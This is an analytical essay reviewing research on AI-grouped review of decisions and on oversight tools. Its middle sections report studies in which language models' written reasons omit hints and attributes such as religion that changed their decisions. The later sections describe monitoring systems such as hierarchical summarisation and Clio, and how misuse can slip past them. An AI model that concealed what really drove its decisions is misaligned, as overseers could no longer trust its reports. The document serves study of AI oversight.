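Turning a doubt into a fact is harder to excuse than leaving out a finding, because a summary has to omit some findings and the software may have counted freely reworded ones as missing. When asked directly, Gemini identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time, so it could usually recognise the kind of doubt that its summaries lost. A review team could therefore have a model record any doubts in a separate field before summarising. A standard similarity score is not a reliable way to detect the loss, because it was about 82% under every condition.

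### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, described past results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models summarised the same 100 abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 89 for LLaMA 3.3 and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

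Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly backfired. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Du and colleagues had more success with an instruction that named what to preserve, although they used different models and texts.

Summaries that human experts wrote for a medical journal's digest were not significantly broader than the articles they covered. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

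Some of these changes would matter little to an expense reviewer. In the detailed results, which cover only the four older models, the total number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that changed past tense to present. The headline measure may therefore mostly reflect changes of tense. Dropping the limits on a claim is more like leaving out a director's approval. With a simple prompt, those four models dropped such limits in 6.5% to 26.5% of summaries. In one example, the original text reported that certain doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, a newer model, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

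### Hundreds of texts in one summary

Both studies condensed one document at a time, while a group summary may have to cover 250 reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 300 opinions on each of ten public questions and had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of them at once. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of how well summaries represented their own opinions, scored the summaries. Average scores rose with the number of opinions summarised, up to about 100, then levelled off.

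A further test used 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for representing everyone else. For opinions with unusual embeddings, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race, the average gap was 0.03 or 0.04. Splitting the opinions at random produced a gap of at most 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the larger gaps.

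These small gaps in the average can hide the complete loss of some reasons. If five reasons in a group of 250 mention an approval and their scores fall from 0.6 to zero, the group's average drops by only 0.012. The model's scores are also rough, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.48.

Models can also invent content when they condense many texts. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise the information on a given topic in sets of documents. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was invented, and inventions were more likely towards the end. Those models are now old, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still found human summaries more informative and more faithful to their sources than those of newer models. The newer models made errors especially when a claim required reasoning or synthesis beyond the source.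 "None of these employees had approval" is roughly that kind of claim, because the model has to combine all 250 reasons to make it.

### Checking the summary against the cases

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Link each statement in the summary to cases | Invented statements | Anything left out |
| Predict the decisions from the summary alone | Summaries too vague to separate refusals from approvals | Lost reasons that do not change the prediction |
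| Change a fact in the source and summarise again | Omission of that fact | Facts nobody thought to change |
| Have a second model write a summary | Details that only one summary includes | Details that both omit |

Links to cases are practical at scale. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes software that processed 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation and supported its 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 word-for-word quotations. A reviewer can check a quotation in seconds, but "hotel bill over the nightly limit" would pass this check for claim B because B's reason contains those words. GloVE's entailment check has the same weakness, and so do fidelity scores, which measure how well a summary predicts the decisions.

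Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omissions are the most common failure in AI-written summaries of medical records. Their detector learned which details matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widespread. It costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, so checking 40 groups at that price would cost about $5 at most. The cost could be higher if 250 reasons are longer than a patient's record. An employer would also need good human-written summaries to train the detector, and many have none.

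A general-purpose model is a poor substitute. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are bad at noticing missing text, and that they do worse when less is missing, so one lost approval among 250 reasons is a particularly hard case. The models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A fixed form with a line for "approval" might help in the same way, because an empty line is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

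Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. For claim B, this would mean deleting the approval from the reason and summarising again. If the summary stays the same, it probably never reflected the approval. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one covering a given fact and one omitting it, using four models. The score was the chance that the method ranks a random omission as more suspicious than a random covered fact, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, and the best check based on the text alone scored 0.64. But rewording the source also changes the summary, and adjusting for this lowered the method's scores to between 0.59 and 0.62.

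When a second summariser disagrees with the first, the disagreement can be hard to interpret, because two good summaries may differ. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled the main argument in each of 1,260 public comments on a US food-aid rule. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. Yet all four put the main argument in the same category for only 1.4% of comments, and they chose three or four different categories for 78%. One shop worker's objection received labels about the burden on small shops and about wasted stock, and both fit what the worker wrote.

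Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories raised full agreement to 30%, but their labels for the main argument still matched the human labels only 41% to 70% of the time. Agreement between summarisers is therefore weak evidence that a summary is right, especially when a fixed list limits what they can write. Disagreement may be more useful, as a prompt for a person to check again. After seeing the models' labels for 40 comments, a human annotator revised 21 of the original labels, and nine of those revisions introduced an argument that no model had named in the first round.

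### Influences that the reasons do not mention

None of these checks tests whether the written reasons are true. To test that, researchers change one thing in the input, note whether the answer changes, and then see whether the reason mentions what they changed.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers gave models hints, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. Models switched to the hinted answer far more often than to other answers, so the hint must have influenced many of them, but their written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

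Later results are better but depend on how acknowledgement is measured. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models with publicly available weights acknowledged the hints they had used in 69.7% of cases according to one classifier and 82.6% according to another. Many models also write long working before a short answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two can differ in what they acknowledge. An employer that stores only the final answer may lose the more revealing text. Anthropic has since said that its newer models no longer follow such hints, which would make the test uninformative for them, but other researchers dispute this.

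Planted hints, such as a remark from a professor, are artificial, and expense claims don't contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without using such hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" to two questions even though the answers contradict each other, and give a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

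The closest evidence to the expense example comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, such as gender or formal writing. Software then made two versions of each file, one with the attribute strengthened and one with it weakened or removed, and the tested model made a decision on each version.

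One changed decision could be due to chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared the number of changes in each direction. If an attribute has no effect, approvals should turn into refusals about as often as refusals turn into approvals. They called an attribute's influence unmentioned if the imbalance was larger than chance would likely produce and the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

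All seven models were influenced on at least one task by factors they did not mention, which shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its justification for the refusal treated the ratio of debt to income as decisive, while its justification for the approval said good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither justification mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

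The rewritten files may have differed in other ways too. An automatic quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for this reason, but it may have missed some flawed ones. The method can also only find influences that a person or a model proposes for testing. The researchers gave a model 40 biases and instructed it to hide them, and the method detected 34.

### Grouping by wording and grouping by cause

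If reasons leave out causes, software that groups them by text will not reliably group decisions by cause. In the loan example, the "debt too high" group could include some applicants whom the model refused because of a sentence about religion and others whom it would have refused without that sentence. Religion could also influence refusals that cite a short credit history, which the software would put in a different group.

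Errors that share a hidden cause, like the Sunday journey in the earlier taxi example, can also be split between groups. Suppose the cause leads to 100 wrong refusals, and the system writes "receipt illegible" for 50 of them and "purpose of trip unclear" for the other 50. Each set is grouped with 200 correct refusals that have the same wording. The reviewer then has two groups, each 20% wrong, and neither summary mentions Sundays.

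Changing the dates in both groups to a Monday and rerunning the system can expose this, if the Sunday journeys were the only cause. Software can test all 500 claims instead of a sample, because the reviewer only has to read the claims whose decisions changed.

A team could also group cases by which changes reverse the decision. Testing five standard changes, such as a clear receipt or a lower amount, on 10,000 claims would take 50,000 extra runs. Some claims would remain ambiguous. If a Sunday journey and a faint receipt are each enough for the system to refuse a taxi claim, correcting only one would not reverse the decision. The changes must also be realistic, since a new date could contradict the one on the receipt.

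### Finding errors with imperfect reasons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded to the hint studies in 2025 by arguing that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. Acknowledgement rates of 70% to 83% give this some support, because a reader would learn about most of the hints that influenced the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite an argument that models need their written reasoning to solve sufficiently complex tasks, which makes it worth monitoring even if it leaves things out.

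The paper's results show that models often cite sensitive attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Across the three tasks, the paper's tables have 131 entries in which a model did not show an unmentioned influence found in at least one other model. The paper attributes 83% of such entries to the model citing the attribute, but the tables mark only 40 of the 131 (31%) that way. Those 40 are uncertain evidence of honest reasoning, because the method could drop frequently cited attributes before testing whether they had any effect.

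A false reason can also expose an error, although a reason that sounds correct does not show that the decision was right. If the system refuses a £170 hotel bill for exceeding a £150 limit when the limit is £180, the reviewer can overturn the refusal whatever caused it. The two loan decisions would look suspicious side by side because they treat the same debt ratio in opposite ways.

To spot such contradictions, the reviewer also needs to see approved claims. Reading ten similar ones for each of the 40 groups would add 20 hours to the original 22.

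## Experiments with people who review

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer who opens a wrongly refused claim will recognise the mistake. Whether reviewers do may depend on what they read first, how much effort a check takes and how often they find anything wrong. Researchers have studied all three. In the experiments described here, participants predicted an AI system's decisions, judged single cases or gave opinions about a tool, but none were asked to give one verdict for a whole group.

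### Predicting the AI's decisions

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) compared giving each prediction its own explanation with giving similar predictions a shared one. The idea came from dairy farmers testing a model that predicts disease in cows. They often saw the same prediction for several similar animals, and thought they would learn more about the herd from a shared explanation.

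The explanations were counterfactuals, each naming a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. In the experiment, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In this simplified example, it predicts a lower income for all three people:

| Person | Weekly hours | Hours needed, separate explanations | Hours needed, shared explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 43 | 50 | 50 |
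| Mary | 40 | 62 | 50 |
| Joe | 22 | 45 | 50 |

To find a shared explanation, the software generates a separate one for each of five similar people and identifies the features that these explanations change most often. It then tries values of those features taken from people with the opposite prediction, and keeps the values that work for the most members of the group.

A shared target is easier to remember, but it doesn't show each person's own threshold. Joe, for example, needed only 45 hours. Similarly, "the system would have paid these hotel bills at £150" can be true of a whole group of bills even if the limit is £180.

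The 207 participants predicted the model's output for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the model's answer and an explanation. They then made 40 more predictions without help.

| Explanations during training | Correct in the test | Gain over training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Shared | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Shared, with a hint that the person belonged to a group | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

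The best result beat separate explanations by less than one question in 40, and the main analysis found no significant difference between the conditions. A test for a trend was significant (p = 0.013), but it appears to rank the conditions question by question, which ignores differences between participants. Participants were also right about 80% of the time from the start, so they had little room to improve.

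The bigger limitation for grouped review is that the model classified every case in the experiment correctly. Participants had no AI errors to catch, so the study can't show whether a shared explanation makes a deviant case easier or harder to spot.

Warren and colleagues also examined the order of the cases, which was random. Participants tended to do better on sets of similar people that appeared close together, and the link was strongest with the hint (a correlation of −0.69 between gap size and accuracy). The researchers recommend showing grouped cases in an unbroken sequence. That seems sensible, but the correlation is based on only eight sets and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

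An earlier experiment by Rawal and Lakkaraju was closer to a review task. Its 21 participants looked for bias in a model using summaries of how it treated different groups of people. According to Warren and colleagues, the summaries seemed to help, but it is unclear whether the differences were significant.

Participants in the GloVE user study also predicted decisions, this time those of an AI judge. Two groups received different sets of rules and scored 60% and 58%, a difference of about two answers out of 90 if the groups were the same size. Because both groups received rules, the study can't show whether either set was better than none.

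Gajcin and colleagues say participants struggled to understand GloVE's explanations although these were highly faithful, and they see a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. Participants may also have struggled because the rules often failed to match the judge's verdicts. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset on which they report that GloVE's rules matched one judge's verdicts 74% of the time and the other's only 60%. If the study used the second judge, a participant who applied the rules perfectly would have scored about 60%.

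Participants rated GloVE's rules higher than the alternative on every measure of satisfaction, but the paper reports a significant difference only for perceived usefulness (p = 0.04). When a study tests several ratings, one result at that level can easily be due to chance. Even if participants did find the rules more useful, they did not predict noticeably better with them.

### Opinions about grouping tools

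The CLEAR survey by Yehudai and colleagues collected only opinions, from 12 practitioners. Three-quarters of them said they currently looked for errors by hand. They rated the tool highly for saving time, and gave 4.33 out of 5 to a set of features that included its potential to find issues they would have overlooked. The study reports no timings and no check on whether those issues were real.

Participants rated trust lower, and some complained that the descriptions of issues were vague or that they couldn't tell which errors were most serious. Users asked for severity labels, which an expense reviewer would also want in order to find the costliest mistakes first.

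Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied how people review without such a tool. They gave 12 people with marking experience two exercises, each with 41 student answers that an AI system had marked. Participants had 20 minutes to check all 82 marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every test again themselves. They later called this inefficient, and some said the task made them feel frustrated, bored or useless.

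Participants then suggested better ways to choose what to read, such as looking at tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and borderline cases where an AI mistake could make a student fail. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, but those answers would be a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

All four workshop groups included ways to sort or group the answers when they designed their own software on paper. Two groups deliberately left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests and provided one button to finish the task. The designs come close to grouped review, but Faas and colleagues did not test whether they would help people catch more wrong marks.

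One participant felt bad about taking away marks that the AI had wrongly awarded. A reviewer with the same feeling might correct harsh decisions and leave generous ones alone. A study of grouped review should therefore count harsh and generous mistakes separately.

### The effort of checking

People often accept an AI system's wrong answer even when it comes with an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is partly a choice, because accepting the answer takes no effort, while checking an explanation may take as much work as doing the task alone. If they are right, explanations that make checking much easier should help.

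Five experiments with 731 people in total tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake. The measure of overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

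In the first experiment, highlighting made no difference in small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Later experiments replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to check, and the benefit shrank. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned more money.

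This behaviour fits the earlier break-even rule for deciding whether a case is worth reading. Without calculating anything, participants checked more when checking took little effort or mistakes had serious consequences.

A short group summary doesn't necessarily make the decisions faster to check. A reviewer can read "Hotel bill over the nightly limit" in a few seconds, but still needs three minutes to open each claim and look for an approval. In the mazes, the explanation itself exposed the error. A summary of 250 refusals could also expose errors if it included a table with one line per claim showing the amount, the limit and any approval. At five seconds a line, checking all 10,000 refusals would take about 14 hours, less than the 22 hours for summaries and ten exemplars per group. However, the table would reveal only mistakes that show up in those columns, and the software might fill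 in some of them wrongly.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures of this kind, such as a forced wait. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

### Written reasons in a field experiment

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested an AI's written reasons in real work. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, had received 531 proposals for improving access to health care and had to decide which to pass to the next round. 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged a random 48 of the proposals, one at a time. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or its recommendations with written reasons.

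A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as objective (such as whether a prototype existed) and two as subjective (such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth a judge's time). The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. Screeners without AI advice did not know what GPT-4 had recommended.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Recommendation only | With written reasons |
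|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, raising agreement by 12 percentage points. AI advice affected experts and non-experts in broadly similar ways, so expertise seems to offer little protection against a persuasive reason in subjective decisions.

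These proposals had no official right answers, so agreeing with the AI more often is not necessarily a mistake. Lane and colleagues also compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges. By those ratings, screeners who saw only the recommendations selected better proposals than both those who had no AI advice and those who also saw written reasons. This supplementary analysis is weaker evidence than the main results, but it gives no sign that the reasons improved the decisions.

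Time pressure may explain part of the effect. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each proposal, and GPT-4 wrote a reason of around 200 words for each criterion. If all five reasons appeared at that length, reading them alone would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so many screeners probably skimmed.

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion and gave reasons, screeners who made more mouse clicks were more likely to overrule it. They may have checked more closely and found mistakes, or they may have already disagreed and looked for evidence to support their view.

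Expense claims also mix the two kinds of criteria. "No receipt attached" is easy to verify, while "unreasonable cost for the trip" is open to argument. A persuasive summary could lead a reviewer to uphold a whole group of refusals they would otherwise have overturned. To reduce this risk, a team could have the reviewer judge the exemplars in groups based on subjective criteria before seeing the summary. In interviews, several of MIT Solve's screeners asked for a similar chance to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

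### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Participants looked for tools among other objects in pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

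Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that people had been pressing the "nothing here" key too quickly. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections but found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target. The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read the same mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a laboratory session where half of the cases had cancer, and 30% when the cases were mixed into their normal workload, where cancer is rare.

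Signal detection theory helps to explain this by separating a reviewer's ability from their readiness to object. Let H be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound decisions that they reject. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

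A reviewer with a high threshold needs stronger evidence before objecting. Suppose an expense reviewer catches 85% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.7 and a c of 0.3. If wrong refusals become rarer and the reviewer's threshold (c) rises to 0.8, while their ability to tell wrong refusals from sound ones (d′) stays the same, they catch 70% of the wrong refusals and object to 1.6% of the sound ones.

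Raising the threshold can even be sensible when mistakes are rare. Among 400 exemplars with 2% wrong, there are eight wrong refusals and 392 sound ones:

| Threshold | Wrong refusals missed | Sound refusals rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| c = 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall with the higher threshold. But in grouped review, a missed exemplar can do far more harm than a mistaken objection, because catching it might have led the reviewer to reopen a group with dozens of wrong refusals. A mistaken objection wastes at most the 12 hours it takes to read the rest of the group.

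Groups that look uniform are likely to make the problem worse. A reviewer who has seen nine similar refusals, all correct, and a summary that groups the tenth with them has good reason to expect the tenth to be correct too. Random order would break up the run but lose any benefit from seeing similar cases together. These experiments used pictures, so the size of the effect for written claims is uncertain.

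A team can make mistakes less rare by adding cases that it knows are wrong. Adding 36 wrong refusals to the 400 exemplars would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 10%. Reading the added refusals takes less than two hours, and the team can use the share that the reviewer catches to estimate how many real mistakes they miss. The added cases have to be as hard to spot as real mistakes, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

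### AI overseers that reject sound work

Some organisations have a second AI system check the decisions of the first. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in this role. No people judged the cases, so the findings show how AI overseers behave and may not apply to human reviewers.

Each overseer saw a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a set of customer reviews, and a single recommendation from an assistant, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. In half of the trials, the recommended restaurant failed one of the criteria, and one of the reviews always revealed this. Chen and colleagues varied the *trace*, the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer. They used 19 requests and analysed 4,551 judgments. The table gives the averages when the reviews did not identify the restaurant.

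| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Short | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed, with a further claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% |

The detailed traces led the overseers to reject more sound work, but not to accept errors. Their ability to tell errors from sound work, d′, hardly changed, while their threshold for reporting an error, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.58. In the prevalence experiments the threshold moved the other way, and people became less ready to report a target.

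The models behind these averages differed greatly. One version of Qwen rejected 58% of sound recommendations when given no trace and 96% when given the longest one, while the rejection rates of two Claude models changed much less. Qwen was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so sending only low-confidence rejections to a person would not have helped.

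Missing restaurant labels caused much of the problem. In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the overseer's response included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated this complaint and cut the odds of a mistaken rejection by about two-thirds. But three of the five models still rejected more sound recommendations as the traces became more detailed. Chen and colleagues left out the labels to imitate software that collects evidence by topic without preserving where each piece came from. A group summary that reads "three of these claims mention an approval" has the same fault unless it identifies the three claims.

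Mistaken rejections matter more when most of the work is sound. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the items are wrong, a detailed trace is worth having only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a mistaken rejection. Only 200 of the 10,000 expense refusals are wrong. At the same rates of detection and mistaken rejection, detailed traces would help an AI overseer catch about three more of these, but it would also reject about 2,060 more of the sound ones. A person who had to check those rejections would spend 103 more hours reading.

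The high detection rate may not carry over to summaries either, because the overseers always had the evidence of the error in front of them, whereas a summary may omit the director's approval.

### A trial of group rulings

A direct comparison of group rulings with case-by-case rulings may not exist yet, but one would be fairly simple to run. Suppose each reviewer receives 200 refused claims, of which experts have established that eight are wrong, and has four hours. Chance would assign the reviewers to one of three arms:

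- **Single cases.** The claims come in random order, and the reviewer rules on as many as time allows. The other refusals stand.
- **Group rulings.** The claims come in ten groups of 20, each with a summary and three random exemplars. The reviewer gives one verdict per group or reopens it.
- **Groups with single rulings.** The reviewer sees the same groups and summaries but has to rule on each claim separately, and unread refusals stand.

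The third arm would separate the effect of reading a summary from the effect of giving one verdict for many cases. In every arm, the trial would measure how many wrong refusals reviewers left in place, how many correct refusals they overturned and how much time they spent.

As in the earlier calculations, the results should depend heavily on how the mistakes are spread across groups. A reviewer of single cases who has time to read 80 claims will leave 4.8 of the eight wrong refusals standing on average. A reviewer who reads three exemplars per group and reopens any group where they find a mistake will leave only 1.5 if all eight are in one group, but 6.8 if they are in eight different groups. The trial would need to test both arrangements, because testing only one could make grouping look much better or worse than it is.

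These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they read, and the trial could test that too. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in recognition from 85% with single cases to 70% with groups, each arm would need about 160 readings of wrong claims. Reviewers who see random exemplars would read an average of only 1.2 wrong claims each when the mistakes are spread out, so the group arm would need more than 130 people. If the organisers made sure that every reviewer read four wrong claims, about 40 people per arm might be enough, though the trial might need somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar.

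The trial could also vary the summaries, giving half of the reviewers in the group arms accurate ones and the other half summaries that leave out an approval. If both halves overturned the same number of wrong refusals, the exemplars would be keeping reviewers from being misled by bad summaries. If the reviewers with incomplete summaries overturned fewer, the difference would show how many more wrong refusals reviewers miss when the summary is bad.

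## Grouped review in use at AI developers

AI developers have far more text to review than their staff can read, and several have described how they condense it. Their systems mostly condense conversations and the actions of AI agents rather than justifications. Reviewers usually want to know whether a user or an agent misbehaved, and they may not have a stated reason for a decision to compare with the decision itself.

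The steps are still close to those for the expense claims, so these systems provide evidence about summarising and sampling, but not about whether grouping by justification puts wrong decisions in the same group.

### A report on each user

In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance by clicking buttons on websites. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of the feature.

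A language model first summarises each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain images and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). The summary is a few hundred tokens long and has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used.

A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and write a report on them. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also rates the harm, using written definitions and examples of each level, and Anthropic uses the ratings to decide what its staff should review.

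The reviewer starts with the user report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions to check quickly that the evidence exists, and a random sample of others to help judge whether the cited ones are typical. Anthropic may then warn or ban the user.

As with the expense claims, reading individual items can take most of the reviewer's time. If a user has 300 interactions of 10,000 tokens each, the reviewer could read a one-page report on them in a few minutes, but reading ten cited interactions and ten random ones in full would take about ten hours.

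### Harm that no single interaction shows

A request to click a button on a website could come from somebody testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Monitoring systems often use a classifier to score each interaction for harm, then count how many of a user's interactions score too high. If a click farm sends 300 requests that each look harmless, its count is zero, the same as the tester's.

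The second layer of summary can catch the click farm because it works from descriptions instead of scores. A model given 300 summaries can detect that they all describe clicks on the same advert, but only if the first layer recorded which advert it was. If every summary contains only "clicked a button on a web page", the user report won't show whether the clicks were fraud or testing. A click farm could also spread its requests over 300 accounts, so that each account's report looks unremarkable.

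Anthropic also instructs the model to flag obviously harmful activity that the written definitions don't mention. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions did not specifically cover. An expense reviewer could use a similar instruction to find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to list.

### What the accuracy figures cover

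Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from staff deliberately testing for misuse. They judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete (captured everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No".

They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly", so some had minor faults. Anthropic was rating its own system, and Sumers and colleagues report no outside check.

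At these rates, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries that weren't accurate enough and six that weren't complete enough. These errors would matter little for a click farm, because hundreds of other summaries would show the same pattern. But if a user asked about explosives only once, an incomplete summary of that request could leave out the only evidence. The method should work better for repeated behaviour than for isolated acts, unless the model omits the same important detail every time.

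Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for user reports, where errors from both layers can combine. They call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but say their quality is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They compared the harm ratings with reviewers' verdicts and used the results to improve the prompts, but did not publish the scores.

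Those verdicts may also miss some harmful users. Reviewers opened a user's interactions only if they agreed that the report looked suspicious, so they were unlikely to discover that a harmless-looking report was wrong. Anthropic could measure this by checking a random sample of cleared users. If all 300 users in a sample were innocent, at most about 1% of cleared users could be offenders, at 95% confidence. But staff would have to read the conversations of 300 people who had done nothing suspicious, and Sumers and colleagues cite privacy as one reason to avoid human review of unflagged traffic.

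### Groups that span many users

Clio, introduced earlier as Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, can find patterns that are spread over many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe five stages:

1. Clio records several attributes, or facets, of each conversation. Software calculates simple ones, such as the number of messages, and a language model writes others, such as what the user asked for.
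2. An embedding model converts one of the written facets into numbers, and k-means sorts the conversations into groups. A large run can have thousands of groups.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, for example 1,000 groups under 100 broader headings and ten main ones.
5. Staff explore the groups on a map or as a tree. They can colour the groups by another facet, such as how often Claude refused a request.

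The chosen facet determines which conversations are grouped together. An employer could group expense refusals the same way by using "reason for the refusal" as the facet. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at the prices of the time. Extracting the facets accounts for $45 of that because it requires a model call for every conversation, whereas each group needs only one summary.

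In one safety investigation, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Anthropic does not act automatically on a Clio group alone, so staff used the group as a lead and did not rule on it as a whole.

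### How well Clio sorts conversations

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the chats without being given the topics, then matched each group to the topic that fitted best. The researchers also checked Clio's individual stages by hand, using real conversations.

| Test | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented ordinary chats, 20 topics | 19,476 chats | 94% under the right topic |
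| Invented harmful or unethical chats, 18 topics | 19,488 chats | 84% under the right topic |
| Summaries of real conversations | 200 summaries | 96% accurate |
| Grouping of real conversations | 5,904 assignments | About 97% in a suitable group |

Guessing would have put about 5% of the ordinary chats under the right topic. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the score was lower on harmful chats because some of the topics overlapped and because Claude tends to be evasive about such subjects, which may have affected both its summaries and the quality of the invented chats.

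Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where Clio left out some of the user's requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones. That suits a safety team, but a summary of an expense claim should also keep facts in the employee's favour.

The scores for invented chats show only that Clio can recover broad topics, and finding deviant cases requires much finer distinctions. In a similar test on expense claims, Clio would succeed by putting a refused hotel bill under "hotels", even if its summary omitted a director's approval.

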